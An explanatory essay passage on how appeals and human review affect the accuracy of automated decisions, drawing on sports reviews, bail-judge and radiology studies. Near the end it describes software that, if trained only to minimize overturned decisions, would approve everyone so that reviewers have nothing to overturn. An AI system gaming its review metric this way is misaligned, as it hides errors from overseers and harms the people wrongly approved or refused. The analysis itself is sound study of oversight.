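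The researchers suggest training other models in the same way and comparing their decisions to show that the machine's estimate may be wrong. The models would differ only in choices that the designers could reasonably have made differently, such as the random numbers used to start training. If 35 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 65 would reject her, at least 35 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Unless the lender has reason to think its model is better than the others, there is at least a 35 percent chance that it made the wrong decision.

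The researchers count this disagreement among the grounds that can justify reversing a decision, but that seems too strong. The minimum is always the smaller share of the models, so it can never exceed 50 percent. Disagreement can therefore show that the result depended partly on luck, but not that it was more likely wrong than right. It is a better reason to start a review than to reverse a decision. The lender could measure disagreement in every case and refer the closest splits to a human without waiting for an appeal. This would still miss some errors, because 100 models given the same false record may all agree.

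When the machine's judgment left out an important fact, the challenger has to supply it. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes, earlier drafts and a version history. The flag may have been reasonable given the software's data, but the new evidence could still show that the student didn't cheat. Huang and Grote give a medical example in which a model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

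Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts never increases the expected number of errors, provided that the decision-maker uses them all perfectly. Human reviewers don't, and challengers will submit the facts that help them. The proof therefore supports letting people add evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will make better decisions with it. The case for adding evidence is strongest where the machine predicts poorly or its prediction for the individual is uncertain, because new facts can then improve more on its estimate.

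This would all cost the lender money, because it would have to train additional models, answer queries and read what people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker that cannot provide enough support for appeals should perhaps not automate the decision at all. They also argue that European law may already entitle people to much of this evidence.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

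People who understand how a machine judges them can change the information it uses. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people may be best placed to do this, which could increase inequality over time. They don't measure how often this happens, but the risk depends on what the organization discloses.

Showing Aisha her own debt figure or telling her that similar models disagreed about her reveals almost nothing about how the bank weighs her debt. Letting her test other values is riskier. If she varies only her income and knows that the cutoff lies within a $100,000 range, she can halve the range with each query and locate the cutoff to within $100 after ten queries. If the machine's score is a weighted sum of ten facts and each query returns the exact score, eleven well-chosen queries reveal the whole formula. A limit on queries would therefore protect a complicated model better than a simple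 one, and people could get around it by pooling their results.

Even so, this knowledge wouldn't help Aisha much in an honest appeal. The reviewer has to decide whether the bank was right on the facts at the time, so she can't win by changing her finances afterward, and she would need documents to prove the record wrong. Gaming is more of a danger the next time she applies, though whether it does harm depends on what she changes. Paying off a debt probably makes her a safer borrower, but a student who learns that an engine gives long essays higher scores could add empty sentences and score higher for worse work.

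People can also misuse review requests. In Serie C's 2025–26 season, a club objected to what it considered a tactical use of FVS, a request for a red card against one of its players. The referee found no red-card offense but showed the player a yellow, according to a disciplinary ruling from Lega Pro, which runs the league. The club argued that a review should change a decision only when the video clearly shows a mistake. If reviewers can impose a lesser penalty that nobody was entitled to request, a weak challenge may still be worth making.

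Huang and Grote suggest that challengers who query a model have help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and previous appeals. Behm might not have realized that his personality test mattered, but an experienced case worker could have suggested asking about it. The case worker could also run the queries and pass on only the results that bear on the appeal, which would give the challenger useful evidence without revealing where all the machine's cutoffs are.

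## Who should review, and how much weight should the first judgment carry?

A reviewer often doubts a judgment without being sure it is wrong. The standard of review determines what the reviewer should do then. In a fresh review, the reviewer decides the case as if nobody had judged it before. Under the strictest standards, the reviewer corrects only clear mistakes, as a tennis umpire does when overruling a line judge. Under a standard between these two, the reviewer might reverse any judgment that is more likely wrong than right.

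### What a stricter standard costs

A stricter standard lowers both r and f in the accuracy formula, where r is the share of appealed errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of appealed right judgments that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The table shows one reviewer applying four standards to the appeals in the earlier example. Wrong judgments usually give the reviewer a stronger impression of error than right ones do. The strength of that impression follows a bell curve for each kind of judgment, and the two curves overlap and have the same width. The second standard gives the same r and f as before.

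| Evidence needed to reverse | r | f | Wrong per 10,000 if the machine errs 5% of the time | Wrong per 10,000 if it errs 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | | | 500 | 10 |
| Slight | 98% | 20% | 342 | 46.0 |
| Fairly strong | 90% | 5% | 330 | 16.4 |
| Strong | 73% | 1% | 357 | 9.1 |
| Nearly conclusive | 43% | 0.1% | 413 | 8.5 |

Demanding nearly conclusive evidence leaves 83 more errors than the second standard when the machine errs 5 percent of the time, but roughly halves the errors with the more accurate machine.

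The difference comes from the share of appeals that are well founded. About half the appeals against the first machine are well founded, so modest evidence is enough to make an error more likely than not. Only about 2 percent of the appeals against the second machine are well founded, so to conclude that it probably erred, the reviewer needs evidence about 50 times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

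Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Let p be the probability that the first judgment is wrong, M the harm of leaving an error in place and W the harm of a wrongful reversal. Reversing does less harm on average when pM > (1 − p)W, which gives

p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly denying a treatment is four times as harmful as wrongly paying for one, a reviewer should overturn a denial whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20 percent.

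A reviewer should give weight to a machine's accuracy record only in cases similar to those that produced the record. If a patient proves that the insurer's software used someone else's diagnosis, its accuracy with correct diagnoses is irrelevant, and the reviewer should decide the case afresh. If the patient disputes only how the software weighted correct facts, its record matters much more.

### Cricket's umpire's call

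Cricket has a precise rule for doubtful cases. A bowler aims the ball at the wicket, three stumps with two small bails on top, and a batter defends it with a bat. If the ball hits the batter's leg when it would otherwise have hit the wicket, the batter can be out "leg before wicket," or lbw. The umpire has to predict a path the ball never took, so nobody can check the decision by seeing where the ball went.

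The England and Wales Cricket Board (ECB) sets out the procedure for its domestic matches in *Decision Review System* (2026). The batter or the fielding captain has 15 seconds to request a review and can't withdraw it. Players on the field may consult each other, but the dressing room may not signal to them. A third umpire, who has replays and microphone recordings, learns the original call and checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball didn't touch the bat first.

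Ball tracking then shows where the ball bounced, where it struck the batter and whether it would have hit the wicket. The batter can't be out if the center of the ball bounced outside the line of the stumps on the batter's leg side. The other two findings have a margin half a ball wide, or about 3.6 centimeters. This table gives the rule for the wicket when the other conditions for lbw are clearly met.

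| Predicted path | Umpire said "out" | Umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| The center of the ball hits the wicket | Out | Out |
| The ball clips the wicket, but its center passes outside | Out | Not out |
| The ball misses the wicket | Not out | Not out |

The middle row is "umpire's call," which applied to Joe Root of England against India at Lord's in July 2025. Umpire Paul Reiffel had given him not out, and tracking showed the ball only clipping leg stump, so he stayed in (Wisden, 2025). Root would have been out on the same evidence if Reiffel had given him out.

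The margin for where the ball struck the batter works similarly. If the batter tried to play a shot, a "not out" call changes to "out" only if the center of the ball was in line with the stumps, and an "out" call is overturned for this reason only if the whole ball was outside that line. A "not out" call also stands if the ball struck the batter three meters or more from the stumps, because the system would have to predict the ball's path over such a long distance. That threshold drops to 2.5 meters if the ball had traveled less than 40 centimeters after bouncing.

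Each team in English domestic cricket normally gets one failed review per innings, but a review that fails only because of umpire's call doesn't count toward that limit. Teams therefore risk less when they challenge close calls. If u is the chance of an umpire's call, the threshold from the earlier section falls from L / (G + L) to (1 − u)L / (G + L). A team that would otherwise need a 20 percent chance of success needs only about 13 percent when a third of such reviews end in umpire's call.

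For other evidence, such as a faint sound as the ball passes the bat, the third umpire needs "a high degree of confidence" to recommend a change. The rules forbid the third umpire from reporting probabilities, so an umpire who is 80 percent sure of an error may have to call the replays inconclusive. That keeps the game simple, but an organization trying to find a machine's faults should record how sure the reviewer was.

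### How often cricket reviews succeed

ESPNcricinfo's *Which team uses the DRS best?* reports that 325 of 1,141 reviews in Tests, the longest form of international cricket, overturned the umpire's decision between September 2017 and March 2020. That is 28 percent, about half the rate for ABS in 2026. Batters did better than fielding captains, probably because a batter often knows whether the bat touched the ball.

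The lower rate doesn't show that cricketers choose their challenges badly. A cricket team can be right that the ball would have clipped the wicket and still fail to change the call, whereas in baseball any pitch that touches the zone is a strike. In 2020, ESPNcricinfo found that 22 of 64 unsuccessful reviews against the umpire Chris Gaffaney had ended in umpire's call. *22 Reviews, 0 Success* (Kumar, 2026) reported 22 consecutive failures for the Indian bowler Ravindra Jadeja, which may also include some balls that tracking showed hitting the stumps.

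The Cricket Monthly compiled a database of more than 2,100 Test reviews up to March 2017. The database can't show a detection rate because it leaves out decisions that teams should perhaps have challenged but didn't.

### Is the margin justified?

Players have objected to umpire's call for years. In 2021 India's captain, Virat Kohli, called it confusing and suggested that a batter should be out if any part of the ball was hitting the stumps. The International Cricket Council (ICC) kept the rule, as *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks* reported. In 2024 England's captain, Ben Stokes, asked the ICC to abolish it after a Test in which Zak Crawley was out on umpire's call. ESPNcricinfo's *Umpire's call offers vital shade of grey* described a contact so slight that the television graphic didn't match Hawk-Eye's data.

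People who built the technology give different reasons for the umpire's call rule. Ian Taylor, who ran the tracking company Virtual Eye, told Scroll.in that reviews existed to remove obvious "howlers" and that the system was predicting the ball's path, not measuring it. Hawk-Eye's founder told Wisden that the rule was a way to "sell" reviews to umpires who feared having their mistakes exposed, and did not reflect a margin of error in the tracking.

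The margin fits the founder's account better because it covers balls predicted to clip the wicket but not balls predicted to miss narrowly, whereas a margin for measurement error would cover both. An "out" decision is overturned if the ball is predicted to miss by a millimeter, although that prediction is probably no more certain than a prediction that the ball will clip the wicket by a millimeter.

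Its width is also hard to justify without knowing how large the errors are. If predictions were typically off by one centimeter, a ball shown overlapping the wicket by two centimeters would have hit it about 98 percent of the time, yet a "not out" call would still stand. If they were typically off by three centimeters, the figure would be about 75 percent, and the case for keeping the umpire's decision would be stronger.

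Deferring to the first judge also preserves any bias the judge has. The Indian bowler Ravichandran Ashwin complained that Reiffel never gave umpire's call decisions India's way. Wisden checked 21 such verdicts in India's matches and found that 11 had favored India. That refutes his claim, but 21 cases are too few to rule out a modest bias.

Since 2025, according to the ICC, the target has been the actual outline of the stumps and bails, which leaves less room for argument. Another change that year is harder to defend. Suppose an umpire gives a batter out because a fielder caught the ball off the bat, but the review shows that the ball missed the bat, so the third umpire checks for lbw instead. Under an older edition of the rules, the ICC's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, the third umpire had to treat the original lbw decision as "not out." It now counts as "out,"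 according to Outlook India's *ICC Introduces New Playing Conditions Across Formats*, so a result of "umpire's call" dismisses the batter.

But the new rule gives weight to a judgment the umpire never made. The umpire thought the ball had touched the bat first, which rules out lbw. Automated decisions can raise the same problem. If an insurer denies a claim over a missing form, and the reviewer finds the form but notices another possible reason for denial, the reviewer should assess that reason without giving weight to the original denial.

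### A margin for an AI judge

In cricket, the margin for overturning an umpire's decision allows for error in the ball-tracking system used to review it. When a human reviews a machine's judgment, the margin should therefore depend on how much human reviewers vary, not on the machine's confidence score. Otherwise, a wrong judgment would be harder to overturn just because its score was high.

For example, suppose an engine scores essays, and trained graders reading the same essay typically differ by one point from the average that many graders would give it. If the engine's score is exactly that average, a single grader will disagree with it by more than two points about 5 percent of the time. A rule that keeps the engine's score unless the grader differs by more than two points would therefore change few accurate scores. Averaging two independent graders would reduce the typical variation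 to about 0.7 points, so a margin of 1.4 points would protect accurate scores equally well and catch smaller errors.

Even a sensible margin can hide a consistent error. If the engine scored every essay one point too low, a grader's score would be more than two points higher only about 16 percent of the time, so most appeals would fail. The average difference over many randomly chosen essays would reveal the error, just as comparing two trackers over many pitches can reveal a shifted strike zone. The organization should therefore record how far the reviewer's score differed even when the original score stands. Cricket similarly reports umpire's call separately from other failed reviews.

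### Judges who override an algorithm

A standard of review works only if reviewers can tell when the machine is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. In deciding whether to release people awaiting trial, the judges could by law consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored both risks from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges saw its recommendation along with information it didn't use.

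The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18 percent of the algorithm's recommendations overall, 12 percent when it recommended release and 54 percent when it recommended detention. Because it recommended release far more often, judges made roughly as many decisions that were harsher than its recommendation as decisions that were more lenient.

Simply comparing outcomes when judges followed the advice with outcomes when they rejected it would be misleading. A detained defendant can't miss court, so nobody knows what that person would have done if released. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both predict it equally well.

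The researchers dealt with both problems by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. To estimate how people detained by some judges would have behaved if released, they relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Very lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the trend across judges indicated what would happen if all of them went free.

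Compared with an algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. They didn't override it more often than the weaker judges, or choose defendants who differed noticeably on the facts it did have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on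 release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

It would be hard to turn this into a rule for choosing reviewers. The two groups had similar years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to show reliably who was good. An organization can test reviewers more directly on cases whose right answers it already knows, but it needs many such cases. A test with 400 correct judgments could usually distinguish a reviewer who wrongly reverses 5 percent of them from one who wrongly reverses 10 percent, but a test with 100 couldn't do so reliably.

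The judges made the original decision in every case, with the algorithm's advice in front of them. They weren't hearing appeals, so nobody had selected the cases that looked wrong. Appeals might give reviewers a better starting point and a reason to look for a particular mistake. Misconduct also isn't all that matters in bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that another pretrial tool's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a new crime was considered harmful enough. Still, the judges' results are a reason not to assume that a human with the power to override a machine will use it well.

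### Deference is a different problem

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias, in which people follow a machine too readily, and algorithm aversion, in which they follow it too little. In an appeal, automation bias lowers r because the reviewer leaves the machine's errors in place, and algorithm aversion raises f because the reviewer rejects correct judgments. The same reviewer can make both mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed earlier experiments in which people discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice.

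An override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is correcting errors or reversing correct judgments. If a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 judgments and a reviewer reverses 100 judgments, the reviewer may have corrected every error or none. An agreement rate doesn't show how much the machine influenced the reviewer, either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. Some of them would presumably have made the same decisions without it.

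To measure how much people defer to an algorithm's advice, researchers need similar cases decided without it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* could make this comparison because bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the algorithm had recommended release.

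Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. Misconduct rates barely changed, so public pressure had made the judges more compliant without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. An organization could produce the same result by blaming reviewers for bad reversals but never for errors they leave in place.

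### Why a second opinion may not help

A study of radiologists gives more direct evidence about how experts combine a machine's predictions with their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the images.

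The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to them but didn't improve accuracy on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain.

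The researchers explained this by comparing how radiologists changed their minds with how they should have. Their model gives one weight to the AI's evidence and another to the radiologist's own evidence, and both weights equal 1 for someone who uses the evidence perfectly. The best estimates were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own. At a weight of 0.26, an AI prediction that should multiply a radiologist's estimate of the odds of a disease by ten would multiply it by only about 1.8.

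Radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and thinks disease is possible, and the AI then gives a moderately high probability because of the same shadow. The AI may have added no new information, but the radiologist becomes more worried anyway. Radiologists therefore gave too little weight to useful predictions and reacted to others that added nothing to what they had already seen.

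The AI in this experiment, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of newer systems. The errors in combining evidence may be more lasting because the radiologists make them. The experiment also uses specialists' opinion as a substitute for the truth, though the main findings held when this substitute was constructed in several other ways.

### Ways to arrange the review

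A blind reviewer judges the case without seeing the machine's verdict. The radiology experiment came close to testing this, because radiologists read some cases without the AI. Their average accuracy was about the same either way, but they did better without the AI when its prediction was uncertain. After accounting for the cost of radiologists' time, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that either the AI or an unaided radiologist should decide most cases. This supports hiding the verdict from appeal reviewers at first, at least when the machine's prediction was uncertain. The experiment didn't test whether blind review is better at catching errors in appealed cases where the machine's prediction was highly confident.

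It is hard to keep reviewers blind to the machine's decision when people appeal only one kind of outcome. A reviewer who sees only rejected loan applications, for example, knows that the machine rejected each one. Mixing in randomly chosen approvals and unappealed rejections would hide the machine's decision and also serve as a random audit.

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons could help them find a false fact or an irrelevant factor, but it could also persuade them to accept a bad decision. The bail judges knew which factors produced the risk scores and were trained in the scoring system, yet most made poor overrides. Because every judge had this information, the study can't show whether it helped. Neither the bail study nor the radiology experiment involved a language model, which can write a fluent defense of a wrong verdict. A useful test would include known errors, show the model's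 reasons to randomly selected reviewers, and measure r and f separately.

Requiring two independent reviewers to agree can make reversals safer. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, with r at 90 percent and f at 5 percent, could change a judgment only if a second, equally good reviewer agreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, r would fall to 81 percent and f to 0.25 percent. A single reviewer who applied a stricter standard to reach the same f would correct only about 55 percent of appealed errors.

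With the machine that errs once in a thousand judgments, this arrangement would leave about 7 errors per 10,000 judgments, compared with 16 after a single review and 10 without appeals. It would also add little work, because the second reviewer would look only at cases the first wanted to reverse, about 14 of the 204 appeals. With the machine that errs 5 percent of the time, errors would rise slightly, from 330 to 339.

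These benefits depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If the same misleading document fooled both of them in half the cases where it fooled one, the accurate machine's errors would rise to about 12, more than with no appeals. So the second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's conclusion. The bail and radiology studies didn't measure how often two reviewers of the same appeal make the same mistake.

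New evidence has the clearest measured benefit. In the radiology experiment, access to the patient's clinical history brought estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion. This gain was modest, but the AI's predictions produced no significant average gain. Extra information can also mislead. In the bail study, the weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. Reviewers should probably have to state which new fact justifies a reversal, so that someone can later check whether such facts predict errors.

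A second machine could review far more appeals than people can, with a human approving each result. Its value depends on how often it repeats the first machine's mistakes, which an organization can measure by running both on cases with known answers. Human approval adds little if the person simply accepts the second machine's recommendation, and the bail results suggest that rejecting it may often lead to a worse decision. Human reviewers may be more useful if they handle only cases where the machines disagree, and decide before learning which machine gave which answer. Neither the bail study nor the radiology experiment tested that arrangement, so an organization using it should have people independently check a random sample of the cases where the machines agree.

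## How does the prospect of appeal change the first judge?

The accuracy formula for appeals assumed that the first judge makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone can appeal. But an official who expects a review might take less care because someone else will catch the mistakes, or more care because a public reversal is embarrassing. The official might also lean toward whichever decision would cause less trouble if wrong. Tennis and baseball provide evidence on all three responses, because cameras tracked the ball before and after players could challenge a call.

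### Tennis before and after challenges

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares men's matches from before and after professional tennis began introducing Hawk-Eye challenges in March 2006. Hawk-Eye was already tracking the ball at some tournaments before then, so the researchers could measure officials' accuracy in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. Officials never saw Hawk-Eye's result before making a call.

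Hawk-Eye's records showed where each ball bounced and who won the point, but not what the officials had called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, or play went on for at least three more strokes, the officials had presumably called it in. If every shot in a rally landed in but the last player to hit the ball lost the point, they had presumably called that shot out. A second serve after a first serve that landed in also suggested that the officials had wrongly called the first one out.

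For the later matches, the researchers also used challenge records to restore the original call wherever Hawk-Eye had overturned it. They checked this procedure against video of 43 matches and found that it linked 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

Officials' calls changed most for balls that landed close to the line. Without challenges, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line. With challenges, that error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the ball's location and speed, the score and the type of match. For balls up to 20 millimeters inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower.

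The 4.1-point fall could easily be due to chance, but mistaken "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points in the next 20 millimeters. The change just outside the line differed from the average change in those two inside bands by 14.5 points. If challenges had no effect, a gap that large would appear only about 3 percent of the time.

More seriously, tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random. Nearly all the tournaments without challenges were held earlier, and a larger share of them were top-tier events. If officials had begun calling more close balls "in" for some other reason, the change would wrongly appear to be an effect of challenges.

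A senior official from the period told the researchers that umpires' training and assessment hadn't changed substantially and that nobody had instructed them to favor "in." The balls in the two periods were also similar in speed and distance from the line. But among the six events that appeared in both periods, the gap shrank to 10.2 points, which could arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The shift toward "in" is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

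### Why "in" became the safer call

A mistaken "in" call during a rally is easy to correct because once Hawk-Eye shows that the ball landed out, the player who hit it loses the point. A mistaken "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped play. The chair umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that decision too, and a replay may take away a point that a player had already won, as happened to Pavlyuchenkova at Wimbledon.

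Suppose an official thinks a ball has a probability q of being in. Let I be the trouble that a mistaken "in" call would cause the official and O the trouble from a mistaken "out" call. Calling the ball in causes less trouble on average when

q > I / (I + O)

If wrongly calling a ball "in" and wrongly calling it "out" are equally unpleasant, the official should call "in" whenever the chance that the ball is in exceeds 50 percent. If a mistaken "out" is one and a half times as unpleasant, that threshold falls to 40 percent. The official then calls more close balls in without seeing them any differently.

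A simple wish to avoid being overturned doesn't explain the shift as well. Within 100 millimeters of the line, challenges corrected 34 percent of mistaken "in" calls but only 22 percent of mistaken "out" calls, so an official trying to minimize reversals would have leaned toward "out."

Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been too quick to call balls out. Within 100 millimeters of the line, before challenges, they called 15 percent of balls that landed in "out" and 12 percent of balls that landed out "in." With challenges, the rates were 12 and 13 percent. Both this explanation and the first could be true, and the data can't separate them.

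During a match, officials also became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely to after it overturned an "in" call. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was stronger, by about 9 percentage points per reversal. It was also stronger than the reaction to an "out" call that Hawk-Eye had upheld, so being reviewed doesn't fully explain it. But players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

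### Did officials take less care?

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials relied on challenges to correct their mistakes. Within 100 millimeters of the line, their initial error rate was 13.6 percent without challenges and 1.1 percentage points lower with them. This difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that challenges made officials less accurate.

The average combines different results for serves and other shots. The error rate fell by about 2.3 points for other shots but didn't change overall for serves. It rose by 7.3 points for serves within 20 millimeters of the line. Serves travel nearly twice as fast as other shots, so extra attention may not help much with the closest ones. Public reversals may also have discouraged carelessness. If so, officials whose mistakes were corrected privately might behave differently.

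An organization deciding whether to introduce a review system might overlook these changes and estimate only how many of its current errors appeals would correct. The table compares that forecast with what happened in tennis.

| Errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Forecast after corrections, if officials didn't change | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
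| Initial errors with challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Fewer errors remained than the forecast predicted, because officials made fewer in the first place. If all errors were equally harmful and correcting them had no downside, the system would be worth about 32 percent more than forecast. But more mistaken "in" calls remained than predicted. If each of those were more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out," the system would be worth less than forecast despite the lower total. These are raw counts, so some of the differences may come from the mix of tournaments.

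### Baseball umpires moved the strike zone

Baseball umpires also seem to have moved their boundary when challenges began in 2026. Lee and colleagues examined 4.1 million ball and strike calls from 2015 to 2026. For each edge of the zone, they estimated the boundary's position, where umpires were equally likely to call a ball or a strike, and its sharpness, or how quickly calls went from mostly balls to mostly strikes as pitches moved into the zone.

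Both measures had been changing for years, so the researchers projected the 2015–2025 trends to 2026 and compared the projections with the actual data. The bottom and both sides of the boundary had moved further toward the automated zone than the trends predicted. The top edge and the sharpness of the boundary stayed close to their trends. Umpires seem to have moved the boundary without getting noticeably better at telling which side of it a pitch was on.

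The errors changed as this would suggest. From 2015 to 2025, umpires called strikes on an average of 41.9 percent of standard fastballs that narrowly missed the zone. In 2026, they did so on 25.0 percent. Across the six types of pitch the researchers studied, this kind of error fell by 33 to 51 percent.

The rate of mistaken balls on pitches just inside the strike zone hardly changed for most pitch types, but it rose from 13.3 to 18.1 percent for changeups, which are slower than fastballs. If umpires had simply paid more attention, both kinds of error should have fallen.

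Umpires also treated players more equally. In earlier seasons, they had tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which gave those batters an advantage. The difference narrowed in 2026.

Individual corrections had shorter-lived effects. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a larger zone at the same edge for the rest of the game, compared with games in which ABS upheld a similar call. After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to call a smaller one, though the evidence was weaker. The researchers couldn't detect either adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, but they couldn't rule out a small lasting effect. The season-long shift therefore probably didn't come only from umpires learning from individual reversals.

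### A new zone arrived with the challenges

MLB changed the definition of the strike zone when it introduced challenges, so the shift can't be credited to challenges alone. Before 2026, umpires had discretion over the zone's exact boundary, according to Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes*. The MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* examined MLB's data on the proposed zone and found that it would have a lower top and a higher bottom for many hitters. An umpire who learned the new definition might therefore call fewer strikes at the bottom of the zone without thinking about challenges.

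Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same fixed zone and adjusted for changes in the official one. But every umpire got the new zone and the challenges at the same time, so no group experienced only one of them. A league that adopted the new zone a season before allowing challenges would have provided a better test.

The differences between the edges suggest that the new definition wasn't the whole cause. Home plate is as wide as before, so the definition explains the movement at the sides less easily than the movement at the bottom. The top stayed on trend even though the union expected it to be lower for many hitters. This evidence isn't conclusive. ABS also judges a pitch at one flat plane through the middle of the plate, which can affect pitches that cross the plate at an angle.

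Umpires may have started adjusting before 2026. MLB began experimenting with ABS in July 2019 (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, *Inside Baseball*, 2026), so umpires had years to anticipate it. FanSided reported that called strikes well outside the zone fell from 0.077 percent of all pitches in 2022 to 0.032 percent in 2025. If umpires improved partly because they were preparing for ABS, the earlier trend already includes some of its effect, and comparing 2026 with that trend would understate the effect. Umpires may also have been improving for unrelated reasons.

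### When only one team can challenge

Once a baseball team has lost both its challenges, its opponent may be the only side that can contest a call. An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals could then favor the opponent on close pitches. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as evidence that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds during a game.

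A rough count by the baseball site Razzball suggests that any such effect on the number of errors is small. Among 91,034 pitches near the edges of the strike zone, umpires' original calls were wrong about 17 percent of the time when a team had one or two challenges left and 18 percent when it had none. The count didn't adjust for the inning or for whether the opponent could still challenge, so it could easily miss a modest bias.

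Outside sport, the prospect of appeal usually puts unequal pressure on the first judge, because people seldom appeal decisions in their favor. A human caseworker who disliked reversals could avoid nearly all of them by approving every doubtful application.

### Machines that learn from appeals

Reversals put pressure on the people who run a machine, since the machine itself doesn't feel embarrassed. An insurer that finds overturned denials expensive might lower its software's threshold for approving claims, much as tennis officials began calling more balls "in".

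Appeals can also change a machine when developers retrain it on the appealed cases. These cases are attractive training examples because a reviewer has checked the answers, but they can mislead developers about the machine's errors.

In the tennis data, the overturned calls give a misleading picture of officials' mistakes. In the matches with challenges, officials made 879 mistaken "in" calls and 890 mistaken "out" calls within 100 millimeters of the line. Players got 297 of the mistaken "in" calls and 192 of the mistaken "out" calls overturned. A developer who saw only the overturned calls would think that 61 percent of the mistakes were "in" calls, when the true figure was just under half, and might wrongly adjust an automated line judge to call more balls out.

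The distortion can be much worse when people appeal only one kind of decision. Suppose software approves applicants for a benefit if it estimates at least a 50 percent chance that they qualify. In a group of 1,000 applicants who look identical in its data, 400 qualify. The software correctly estimates each applicant's chance at 40 percent and refuses them all. This wrongly refuses 400 people, but approving everyone would wrongly approve 600.

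As in the earlier example, 40 percent of wrongly refused people appeal, as do 2 percent of rightly refused people. That makes 160 well-founded appeals and 12 unfounded ones. If the reviewer decides them all correctly, 240 errors remain.

The developers then retrain the software on the 172 appealed cases alone. The applicant qualified in 160 of them, or 93 percent. Because nearly everyone in this training data qualified, the software approves the next 1,000 similar applicants, 600 of whom don't qualify. None of the 1,000 appeals, so the appeal records show no errors by the new version, even though uncorrected errors have risen from 240 to 600.

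The threshold would keep drifting toward approval. In a weaker group, where only 200 of 1,000 applicants qualify, the same appeal rates would produce 80 well-founded appeals and 16 unfounded ones. Because 83 percent of those who appealed would qualify, the retrained software would approve that whole group too. Nobody appeals an approval, so later appeals would contain no evidence that the software had become too generous. Training it only to minimize overturned decisions would have the same result, because if it approved everyone, reviewers would have no decisions to overturn.

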